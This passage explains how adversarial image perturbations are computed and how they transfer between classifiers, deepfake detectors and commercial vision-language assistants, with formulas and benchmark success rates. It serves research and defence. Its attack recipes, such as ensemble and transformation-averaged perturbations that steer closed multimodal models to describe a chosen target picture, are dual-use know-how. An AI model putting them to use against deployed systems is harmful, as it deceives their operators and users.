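# How adversarial perturbations transfer from one neural network to other networks and to people

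## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to push a neural network towards a chosen answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that name what a photograph shows. In the best-known example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a panda, but labels it a gibbon once a particular faint pattern is added to the pixels. A person comparing the two photographs sees no difference. The pattern looks like random noise, but random noise of the same strength rarely changes the label.

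*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the effect in deep networks and found that a perturbation computed for one network could also mislead another trained on an entirely separate set of images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple account of why such perturbations exist and a way to compute one in a single step. Theorists are still working on the question, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

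When a perturbation computed for one network also affects another, researchers call this transfer. The term covers any effect on a network or person the perturbation was not computed for.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Each runs from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after division by 255. The classifier puts these values through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one score per class. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have 1,000 classes.

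A score can be any number, positive or negative. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities then add up to 1, and raising one class's score by 1 while the others stay the same multiplies that class's odds by about 2.7.

Many ImageNet classes are too fine for experiments with people, who may not recognise a Chesapeake Bay retriever. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore added up the probabilities of all the breeds to get one probability for "dog". Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, pooled classes in the same way, 120 of them for dogs. They worked with the pooled score, which is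 the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows any dog at all:

S(dog) = log Σ exp(scores of dog classes) − log Σ exp(scores of all other classes)

Raising the red value of one pixel slightly shifts every score a little, some up and some down. For a chosen quantity, such as one score, the gradient with respect to the image is a list of 150,528 numbers, each giving the rate at which that quantity changes as one pixel value rises. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights (the constants in its arithmetic), whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

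### Targets and budgets

An untargeted perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class, without specifying which wrong class should replace it. A targeted perturbation raises the probability of a class the attacker has chosen. The difference matters a lot on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, targeted the class the network rated least likely for each image in order to produce more interesting mistakes.

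With no limit on the change, the search could simply paint a new picture. Hence the perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the size of the change. There are two common ways of measuring size:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single value. With a budget of 2 levels on the 0–255 scale, no value may move by more than 2, but all 150,528 may move at once.
- The L2 norm is the length of the whole change: square the change in every value, add up the squares and take the square root. An L2 budget allows a large change in a few places if the rest of the picture stays nearly as it was.

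### Step, sign, clip, repeat

Much of the work on people uses the iterative fast gradient sign method. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it as the "basic iterative method", and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives I-FGSM as another name for it. The attacker first picks a quantity to reduce, usually J(X, t) = −log p(t | X), where p(t | X) is the probability that the network assigns to target class t for image X. J falls as that probability rises. Starting from the original image X₀, the attacker then applies one rule over and over:

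Xₙ₊₁ = Clip( Xₙ − α · sign( ∇J(Xₙ, t) ) )

Here ∇J is the gradient with respect to the image. The method uses only the gradient's sign, so each value moves up or down by the same step α, regardless of how much it affects J. Clipping then keeps each value within ε of the original and within the 0–255 range. The attacker then recomputes the gradient, because it changes as the image changes. The untargeted version uses the true class instead of t and replaces the minus with a plus.

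For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 120, with ε = 2 and α = 1. If the gradient's sign leads to an increase three times in a row, the value goes to 121, then 122, then 123, which clipping reduces to 122. If the sign later reverses, the value drops back to 121.

Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps by a rule of thumb. When ε is 16, the rule gives 20 steps, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget. Elsayed and colleagues used α = 2. The single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the same procedure with one step of size ε. None of these methods is guaranteed to change the network's answer.

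For pictures that people would view on their own screens, Veerabadran and colleagues also rotated, rescaled and shifted the image at random at every step before taking the gradient. This favours perturbations that still work at another size or angle.

The version for L2 budgets is called projected gradient descent, a term that also covers the sign method. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) moved the image along the gradient itself rather than its signs. Whenever the perturbation grew longer than ε, they projected it back to the permitted length. They ran 200 steps for their smallest budget and 2,000 for their largest.

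### Why tiny changes add up

Changes of one or two levels can matter because their effects add up across pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose there are n values and the weights have average size m. If each value goes up by ε where its weight is positive and down by ε where its weight is negative, the score rises by ε × m × n. For a fixed budget ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of pixels.

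For example, an input might have 150,528 values, each with a weight of size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and a perturbation might change each value by 2/255. If every change has the same sign as its weight, every contribution raises the score, for a total rise of 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388, so the score moves by 388 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.03. The two changes are the same size under either norm, but the aligned one multiplies the odds of the class by more than 100,000, while the random one shifts them by about 3%.

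Real experiments give similar results. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a weighted-sum classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. An aligned change of 0.25 per value on the 0–1 scale raised its error rate to 99%. In the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, a network still classified about half of the digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. It classified none correctly after perturbations that were computed for it and were less than a tenth as strong as the noise.

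Deep networks are not weighted sums, though, and researchers dispute how well the linear account applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks respond along straight lines through an image and found significantly more non-linearity in the fast-gradient-sign direction than in a random one. This contradicts the assumption that a network is close to linear where the attack operates. The arithmetic above still shows why direction can matter so much more than size, but it does not establish what happens inside a deep network.

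### Comparing budgets across studies

Some studies state perturbation budgets in L∞ and others in L2, so comparing them requires a conversion. If every value changes by the full L∞ budget ε, measured on a 0–255 scale, the L2 length on a 0–1 scale is ε/255 times the square root of the number of values.

| Largest change per value (levels out of 255) | Largest L2 length, 224 × 224 image | Largest L2 length, 256 × 256 image |
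|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| 16 | 24.3 | 27.8 |
| 32 | 48.7 | 55.6 |

An L2 budget of 30 on a 224 × 224 image is enough to change every value by about 20 levels. Gaziv and colleagues took 30 as the upper end of the range in which random changes leave human recognition intact. They put the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130 and the greatest possible distance at about 388.

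Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, give the same L2 figure of 48.7 for 32 levels, the budget that Elsayed and colleagues used for most of their pictures. That figure fits 224 × 224 images, but Veerabadran and colleagues, who report that experiment again, give the resolution as 256 × 256, which would make it 55.6. This small discrepancy arises because L2 figures, unlike L∞ figures, depend on image size.

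The lengths in the table are maximums, because a perturbation that leaves some values unchanged is shorter. Perturbations of equal length can look different. An L2 budget of 30 would also allow 300 pixels, a patch of roughly 17 by 17, to change from black to white with the rest of the picture unchanged. Guo and colleagues, citing Tramèr and colleagues, point out that an L2 budget above 20 is enough to change what people report by pasting in a target object, without using a network. Claims that a network found something surprising therefore call for some caution when the L2 budget is large.

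### Visible perturbations still count

An image with an adversarial perturbation in it is usually called an adversarial example. Elsayed and colleagues knowingly chose a perturbation of 32 levels, which is noticeable on a screen. They argue that the name still applies, because an adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to cause a mistake, and the definition has never required the change to be invisible.

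The definition also does not require the answer to differ from human judgement. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a classifier of prime numbers, which should give the right answer even if a person in a hurry would give a different one. If the definition did require a difference from human judgement, adversarial examples for people would be impossible by definition, and no experiment could test whether people are susceptible. The definition does not require the perturbation to be invisible either, because changing what a person reports seeing means changing what that person perceives.

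The right answer is harder to define for photographs, since a perturbed image is no longer a photograph of anything. The correct class is assumed to be the label that people gave the clean image, unchanged by a small perturbation. This assumption seems reasonable when pixel values change by at most 2 levels, but it needs more defence at 32.

In some later experiments, the perturbation doesn't have to cause a mistake. Veerabadran and colleagues also computed perturbations that make a network rate a picture of a cat as more cat-like, which is not an error. In that work, a perturbation is designed to push answers in a chosen direction, and the researchers measure how far the answers lean that way.

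### Standard and robust networks

A standard network, which some papers call "vanilla", is trained only on ordinary images. A robust network has gone through adversarial training, in which the network is attacked as it learns. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the goal as finding the weights that minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. In practice, the trainer attacks the current network on one batch of images, updates the weights so that the network gives the perturbed images their original labels, and repeats this with the updated network on the next batch. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier tried a one-step version on handwritten digits, which cut the error rate on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The resistance weakens as perturbations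 outgrow the training budget. Gaziv and colleagues trained networks at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, then attacked them with budgets of up to 50.

### Attacked and unseen networks

An attacked network is one whose gradients were used to compute the perturbation, and any other network is unseen. Papers often call the attacked network "white-box", or the "surrogate" when it stands in for some other target. Gaziv and colleagues instead call the attacked network the "guide model" and use "surrogate" for an unseen network of the same design, trained from a different random start.

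In everyday talk about AI, a "black box" is a system whose inner workings nobody can read. In this literature, "black-box" usually describes an unseen network, meaning one that wasn't used to compute the perturbation, and Veerabadran and colleagues define it this way. The experimenters may have all of that network's weights but leave them out of the computation. They have to leave people out, because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain.

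A test network can be more or less similar to the networks that were attacked. Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks together and kept two others for testing, one standard and one adversarially trained. Both test networks had weights that were new to the attack, but they shared their basic architecture with networks among the ten. Transfer to a network with a quite different design would be a harder test.

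Transfer also comes in degrees. A perturbation aimed at "cat" may make an unseen network classify the image as a cat, misclassify it as something else, or only raise the score for "cat" without changing the classification. An unseen network may also err simply because the perturbation has degraded the image. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern has the same size and nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the photograph's contents. If the original pattern changes the classification and the flipped one does not, general damage to the image is a poor explanation.

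## How often do perturbations fool networks they were not made for?

Published rates at which perturbations fool an unseen network range from under 1% to almost 100%. Most of that spread comes from the test setup: how large the perturbation may be, whether the unseen network has to give one particular wrong answer, which method produced the perturbation, and how similar the two networks are.

### How a transfer test works

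An experimenter perturbs a set of labelled photographs and gives them to an unseen network to classify. For untargeted perturbations, the usual measure is

attack success rate = perturbed images with a wrong label ÷ all perturbed images

For targeted perturbations, only images that receive the target label count as successes.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred methods and compared them under the same settings. They used 1,000 photographs with ImageNet labels and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 16 levels. In most runs they made the perturbations using ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. The unseen networks include three more convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which cut the image into patches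 and compute how the patches relate to one another. They also tested five defended systems, including one robust network.

One weakness of the formula is that it counts every wrong label, even when the network would also have mislabelled the clean photograph. On the robust network in this benchmark, a basic iterative attack scores 39.7% and a far more transferable one 41.4%. On one of the transformers, the same two attacks score 15.7% and 45.3%. Because the robust network's rate barely rises with the better attack, it probably consists mostly of mistakes the network would make without any perturbation. The targeted results support this, since all but one of the targeted methods score 0.3% or less on the robust network.

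Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, avoid this problem by testing only on images that every network labels correctly beforehand. They also report a normalised rate, which is the transfer rate divided by the success rate of a direct attack on the same network. If a direct attack fools a robust network on 30% of images and a transferred one on 6%, the normalised rate is 20%. The 6% alone would make transfer look negligible, but even direct attacks of that size fail on most images.

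### Why one chosen answer is harder to produce

With 1,000 classes, an untargeted perturbation succeeds if the unseen network gives any of the 999 wrong labels, so damaging the picture can be enough. A targeted perturbation has to push the unseen network towards the same class as the attacked network, which damage alone rarely does. A network that picked a wrong class at random for a damaged picture would pick the target about one time in a thousand.

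Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared untargeted and targeted transfer by attacking a standard ResNet-50 with seven methods and testing the perturbations on three standard networks of other designs. With a perturbation budget of 16 levels, the most transferable method had average success rates of 71.9% untargeted and 11.7% targeted. At 4 levels, these rates fell to 14.3% and 0.3%. Plain projected gradient descent reached 6.2% untargeted at 16 levels and never produced the target class. The best method's targeted perturbations worked on ResNet-50 itself for every image at 16 levels, so its low targeted rate on the other networks was not due to failed optimisation.

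More elaborate methods can narrow the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the best targeted method has an average success rate of 77.6% on the seven unseen standard networks, against 85.5% for its untargeted version. That method searches for the most useful combination of image transformations at every step, and its targeted version runs for 300 steps instead of 10. A method that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image drops much more steeply, from 84.5% untargeted to 27.0% targeted.

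### Averaging over networks and transformations

An attacker who keeps optimising against one network eventually exploits details that other networks do not share. In the benchmark, a single large step on ResNet-50 fools that network on 49.2% of images and the seven unseen standard networks on an average of 28.5%. Ten smaller steps fool ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but the unseen networks on only 19.6%.

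One remedy is to attack several networks at once. Wang, Ge and colleagues trace the idea to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), who proposed it in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Their version averages the probabilities that K networks assign to a class. For a target class t, the quantity to reduce becomes

J(X, t) = −log [ ( p₁(t | X) + … + p_K(t | X) ) / K ]

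The attacker then follows the gradient of this combined quantity, which favours changes that work on several networks together. Later researchers also averaged the networks' raw scores or their losses, which changes how much each network counts. With averaged probabilities, each network's gradient is weighted in proportion to the probability that network gives the target. If one network gives the target 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the first network's gradient gets nine tenths of the weight. Averaging the losses would weight them equally.

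Wang, Ge and colleagues reran this basic ensemble attack on four convolutional networks and tested it on four transformers. It succeeded on 54.4% of images on average, compared with 22.8% for the same kind of attack on ResNet-50 alone. The improvement did not extend to targeted perturbations, which succeeded on less than 1% of images for every transformer. A variant that samples many versions of the attacked network's weights averaged 40.7% on the same targeted test, so not all ensemble attacks fail at it.

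The other remedy, which Veerabadran and colleagues also used, is to average over transformations of the image, a method known as expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, within the budget, that works after a random rotation, scaling or shift T:

minimise over δ:  E_T [ J( T(X + δ), t ) ],  with no value of δ larger than ε

Here E_T means the average over random draws of T. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the attacker draws a few transformations, computes a gradient through each one and takes the mean:

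gradient ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇J( Tᵢ(X + δ), t ),  for i = 1 to N

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, drew ten transformations at each step of the attack. They rotated the image by up to 3 degrees, shifted it by up to 3% of its width or height, rescaled it by up to 3% and added faint noise. An attacker can easily combine the two remedies by averaging over networks and transformations in the same step.

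In the 2026 benchmark, even a transformation as crude as randomly resizing and padding the image raises the average success rate on the seven unseen standard networks from 34.3% to 50.9%.

### What the 2026 benchmark found

The table gives untargeted success rates for some of the methods that Wang, Ge and colleagues ran on ResNet-50 at 16 levels. Each rate is an average over the unseen standard networks of one type.

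| Method | ResNet-50 itself | Three unseen convolutional networks | Four unseen transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Ten steps, with a running average of past gradients ("momentum") | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Momentum, with random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| Momentum, with blocks of the image shuffled and rotated | 99.0% | 94.4% | 77.1% |
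| Search for perturbations that still work when the pixels shift slightly | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| Random transformations combined with random noise | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

Every multi-step method here fools ResNet-50 on nearly all images, but their success rates on unseen transformers range from 12% to 95%. Success on the attacked network therefore barely predicts transfer. The strongest method also scores between 61% and 98% on the five defended systems, though the 61%, for the robust network, includes the ordinary mistakes described above.

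### Why published rates are hard to compare

Researchers have often tested new methods against weak baselines. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several newer gradient-based methods do worse than an earlier one that corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby points. The earlier method fools the unseen standard networks 54.6% of the time on average, while two of its successors average 31.5% and 37.7%. Some researchers who proposed attacks based on image transformations had compared them only with attacks that don't transform images, which almost guarantees a favourable result.

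Success rates also depend on how the test is set up. According to the benchmark paper, newer downloads of ResNet networks are harder to fool than older ones with the same name. Some researchers test perturbed images with fractional pixel values that ordinary image files cannot store. Many of the strongest methods also compute far more gradients per image than the methods they beat, and papers do not always report this extra computation.

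The benchmark also has flaws. Its headline averages include ResNet-50 itself, which raises the ten-step attack's result from 19.6% on unseen standard networks to a reported 27.7% overall. The paper describes one method as the state of the art among targeted methods that transform the image, but in the accompanying figures that method reaches 54.0% on the unseen standard networks, while another reaches 77.6%.

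Two careful groups can also get quite different numbers for the same method. The method in the last row of the table scores 96.3% on Swin, a transformer, in the benchmark and 67.2% in the tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues. Both groups attacked a ResNet-50 at 16 levels. Wang's group excluded images that any of the networks already got wrong, and the exact versions of the networks may have differed.

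Wang, Zheng and colleagues object to the usual protocol. They argue that an untargeted perturbation of 16 levels can spoil enough of the picture's content to cause errors in many networks, even if those networks share no particular weakness. (Guo and colleagues' warning about large L2 budgets also applies at this size.) They also showed that how often perturbations transfer depends heavily on the network used to make them. Perturbations made by plain projected gradient descent on a standard ResNet-50 fooled other standard networks 6.2% of the time. Those made by the same method on a robust Swin network fooled standard networks 78.5% of the time, more than any of the specialised methods achieved from the standard ResNet-50. They recommend untargeted tests at 4 levels as the main measure, with targeted tests at 16 levels as a further check.

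### Which pairs of networks transfer well?

In the benchmark, perturbations made on a convolutional network fool other convolutional networks more often than they fool transformers. This may be because similar designs share weaknesses, or because networks of different designs usually differ in their training as well.

Mamede and colleagues separated these factors using deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as real or manipulated. They trained 60 detectors, covering every combination of six network designs ("backbones"), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of deepfakes. Pretraining is the training a network receives before it learns its final task, here either on ImageNet or on face recognition. They then perturbed 2,000 manipulated images with a budget of 8 levels, trying to make each detector classify them as real, and tested the perturbed images on all the other detectors.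 Because there are only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. They counted only images that the tested detector had classified correctly before the attack.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate is when the attacked and unseen detectors share a characteristic, with their other measured characteristics matched. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of attacks, adapted for this study to two classes.

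| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | Attack averaged over random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same deepfake training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Different backbones of the same broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Whether design or training matters more seems to depend on the attack. AutoAttack perturbations seem to depend heavily on the exact backbone, while perturbations that survive random transformations depend more on what the networks learned from. The second attack also transfers better overall, at 19.5% against 7.2%. The two attacks also use different loss functions and stopping rules, so this difference is not purely an effect of the transformations.

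Besides these averages, Mamede and colleagues checked whether a perturbation from any eligible detector fooled the target on each image. Even after excluding detectors that shared the target's backbone or were trained on all of its deepfakes, at least one perturbation succeeded on 64.5% of images. This is an upper bound, since an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which perturbation to use. Still, a low rate from one attacked network is poor evidence that the target is safe. The researchers trained each detector only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

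Adversarial training turns out to matter a lot as well. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, prepared 36 network designs in both standard and robust versions. For their main comparison, they attacked four small designs and tested eight larger ones, using both versions of each, with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16 levels. They reported the accuracy of the unseen networks, so lower figures mean stronger transfer:

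| Attacked networks | Accuracy of unseen robust networks | Accuracy of unseen standard networks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Perturbations from robust networks did more harm to both kinds of target, and the most harm to other robust networks, which is a problem if robust training is used as a defence. That last effect may be partly an artefact, because accuracy under attack also reflects ordinary mistakes, which robust networks tend to make more often. But ordinary mistakes cannot explain the difference between the rows, because both rows use the same unseen networks. The pattern also held between convolutional networks and transformers, in both directions.

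Wang, Zheng and colleagues seemed to reach a different conclusion. They compared four standard and four robust classifiers at four levels and found noticeable transfer only among the robust ones, where the raw rate averaged 5.8%. But direct attacks on the same robust networks succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time, so the normalised rates are between about an eighth and a quarter, depending on the target. Plain attacks on the standard ResNet-50 fooled that network every time and other standard networks 2.8% of the time.

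Sharing a design did not help perturbations transfer between a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. Perturbations made on the standard network fooled the robust one on 0.4% of images, and those made on the robust network fooled the standard one on 5.6%.

To find out whether robust networks are sensitive in the same places, the researchers made a map for each network and image. They marked a pixel value +1 if raising it would clearly increase the network's loss, −1 if raising it would clearly reduce the loss, and 0 if the effect was negligible. They compared the maps using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical maps and around 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was consistently positive for pairs of robust networks and close to zero for pairs that included a standard network.

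The two studies had different results on whether perturbations from robust networks transfer well to standard ones. Awad and colleagues used a perturbation budget four times as large and a method designed for transfer, and they measured accuracy over all images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used plain projected gradient descent and tested only images that every network initially got right. The difference in budget probably matters most. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues raised theirs to 16 levels, perturbations from their robust Swin network had the 78.5% success rate on standard networks mentioned above, in line with Awad and colleagues' result. The two groups also agree on the direction of the effect, since even at 4 levels, perturbations from the robust ResNet-50 affected the standard ResNet-50 more than the reverse.

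Awad and colleagues think the large-budget result arises because adversarial training gives networks similar features, and therefore shared weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues accept this for pairs of robust networks but suspect that the high rates on standard networks reflect damage to the picture. Perturbation size alone cannot explain those rates, because perturbations made on the standard ResNet-50 had the same 16-level budget and reached only 6.2%. The robust network's perturbations must alter something in the picture that standard networks also rely on. Untargeted rates cannot show whether they erase evidence for the right class or add evidence for another.

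Some perturbations also transferred between systems that combine a network with other components. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about pictures, changing only its image encoder, the part that turns pixels into a list of numbers for the language model. Perturbations made with a standard encoder worked on robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Those made with one robust encoder worked on a different robust encoder 6% to 12% of the time, while perturbations made directly for the encoder being tested worked only 13% to 14% of the time.

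They found much higher rates for "purifiers", programs that try to clean a picture before a classifier receives it. Perturbations computed through one purifier succeeded against eight others 58% to 96% of the time at 4 levels. But all the purifiers fed the same standard ResNet-50, and the attack used that network's gradients, so this tested transfer between purifiers, which is easier than transfer to an entirely unseen system.

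### Commercial vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and produces a text answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their main models, so outsiders cannot compute gradients for them. Researchers instead use open image encoders, often versions of CLIP, which was trained to match photographs with their captions. They choose a source picture and an unrelated target picture, and perturb the source until the open encoders represent it much like the target. They then prompt the commercial model to describe the perturbed picture, and use a language model to check whether the description fits the target. This targeted test is demanding because the commercial model could describe the picture in any words.

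*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models from autumn 2026, and *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested slightly older ones. Both used 100 pairs of pictures and a perturbation budget of 16 levels. The figures below come from attacks that computed the perturbation without querying the commercial model.

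| Model | Study | Description judged to fit the target | Description includes every target keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Zhao and colleagues | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 97% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 93% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 81% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 64% | 10% |

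Zhao and colleagues also report a rate of 76% on GPT-6 Luna and over 90% on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Adding two more open networks to the four they attacked raised the rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%.

The gap between the last two columns shows how lenient the main measure is. The judge scores similarity from 0 to 1, and both studies count 0.3 as success, so a description can pass while missing much of what the target shows. The judge still rejects nearly all attempts by an older attack using a single encoder, which scores between 0% and 3% on the three models that Zhao and colleagues list in the table. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had people check 300 of the automatic verdicts, and the people agreed with 93.7% of them.

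*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 1,000 pairs, 15 models from seven companies and a stricter threshold of 0.5. Its method beat earlier ones on every closed model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash. On Claude Opus 4.6, it led an earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' method by 12.3 percentage points. That earlier method was not at full strength, because Yuan and colleagues had switched off a part that gathers extra target pictures.

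Small differences between these rates mean little. With 100 pairs, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and Zhao and colleagues' tables report rates from 60% to 69% for GPT-6 Astra under what appear to be the same settings. Newer models also do not consistently resist attacks better. M-Attack, an earlier attack, had a success rate of 96% on GPT-5 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests and 40% on GPT-6 Astra in Zhao and colleagues' tests. For Claude, the rate was higher on the newer model, at 85% on Sonnet 5.5 compared with 9% on Sonnet 4.6. The two groups used different open encoders and different judges, so some of these differences may come from the tests. It is also unclear how much the commercial models' image encoders differ from the open ones, because the companies do not publish their designs.

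Zhao and colleagues found one case in which extra reasoning about the picture gave little protection. Their attack succeeded on 98% of pairs against OpenAI's older o3 model, which sometimes remarked on odd visual artefacts in a perturbed picture but described the target anyway. Smaller budgets made more difference. At 8 levels, their success rates on the three GPT-6 models fell to between 44% and 51%, and at 4 levels no attack they tried exceeded 20% on any of the three.

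## Why do perturbations transfer between networks?

Two networks trained from different random starts end up with different weights, so it is not obvious why a perturbation computed from one should affect the other. The networks must have something in common, but researchers disagree about what. For example, they may be similarly sensitive to the same pixels, rely on the same faint patterns in the training data, or pack information into a limited number of dimensions in a similar way.

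### Aligned gradients

The most direct account compares the gradients of the two networks. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack's effect should carry over. Suppose an untargeted attacker with an L2 budget of ε moves the image along the attacked network's gradient. For small changes, the unseen network's loss rises by about

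Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖g_unseen‖ · R,  where  R = (g_attacked · g_unseen) / (‖g_attacked‖ · ‖g_unseen‖)

Here g_attacked and g_unseen are the gradients of the two networks' losses with respect to the image, and ‖g‖ is the L2 length of a gradient. R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the unseen network has R = 1, so R is the transferred perturbation's effect as a fraction of the direct attack's. If R is 0.2, the transferred perturbation raises the unseen network's loss a fifth as much as a direct attack would.

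Even a small R can be meaningful. The cosine between two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically has a magnitude of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 is nearly 20 times what chance would give.

The formula also contains ‖g_unseen‖, which doesn't depend on the attacked network. A network with large gradients reacts strongly to small changes in its input, so it is easier to fool, whichever network produced the perturbation.

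Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s. They used six kinds of classifier, each in a simple and a complex version, and trained the attacked and unseen classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 images. When the gradients of two classifiers were more closely aligned, the perturbations computed for them were more similar, and the damage from a transferred attack was closer to that from a direct one. A test on Android malware gave similar results.

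Simple classifiers generally produced more transferable perturbations than complex ones, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. The researchers attribute this to the complex classifiers' loss, which rises and falls abruptly and whose peaks move when the classifier is retrained on a new sample of data. An attacker who increases the loss until it reaches one of those peaks has found a perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of that classifier. This could also explain why, in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, perturbations made in ten small steps fooled ResNet-50 more often than those made in one large step, but fooled other networks less often.

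The alignment account's formula treats the loss as a straight line around the image, which is a reasonable approximation only for small perturbations or fairly smooth networks. The account also can't explain every case of transfer. Perturbations of the digits fooled random forests, which are collections of decision trees with no usable gradients. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and an attack that happened to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the answer.

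Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed sensitivity maps and found that perturbations transferred noticeably only between networks with similar maps, which still fits the alignment account. Between those networks, plain projected gradient descent transferred about as well on average as the strongest specialised method, so a more sophisticated attack apparently helps little when two networks are aligned.

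None of this explains why the gradients of separately trained networks should line up in the first place.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Many directions besides the gradient can change a network's answer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions would work. The squares of these directions' cosines with the gradient can add up to no more than 1, so an attacker who needs only a fraction α of the gradient's full effect can find at most 1/α² of them. If a fifth of the effect is enough to change the label, up to 25 directions can work.

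For two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, an average of 44.28 such directions per image fooled the attacked network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the unseen one. The directions form a continuous region, since a random mixture of them fooled the attacked network 99% of the time and the unseen one 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the averages were only 15.18 and 2.24.

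The perturbations could have an L2 length of up to 5, which is enough to change every pixel of a 28-by-28 digit image by about 46 levels out of 255. People can still read digits after such a change, but it is much larger than the changes allowed in most tests on photographs.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image has to move before a classifier changes its answer, and compared this distance between classifiers. For most pairs, the distance between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one. This held whether the image moved towards an image of another class, along an adversarial perturbation or in a random direction. In one test, the image had to move 1.64 along the adversarial direction to cross the attacked network's boundary, and the boundary of an adversarially trained network was on average another 0.63 away, so a perturbation of length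 5 goes well past both.

This suggests that perturbations transfer because accurate classifiers learn from similar data and so put their boundaries in similar places. To test this, the researchers made perturbations without using any network. They averaged all the images of 3s and all the images of 7s separately, then moved each digit towards the other class along the difference between the two averages, by an L2 length of 4.

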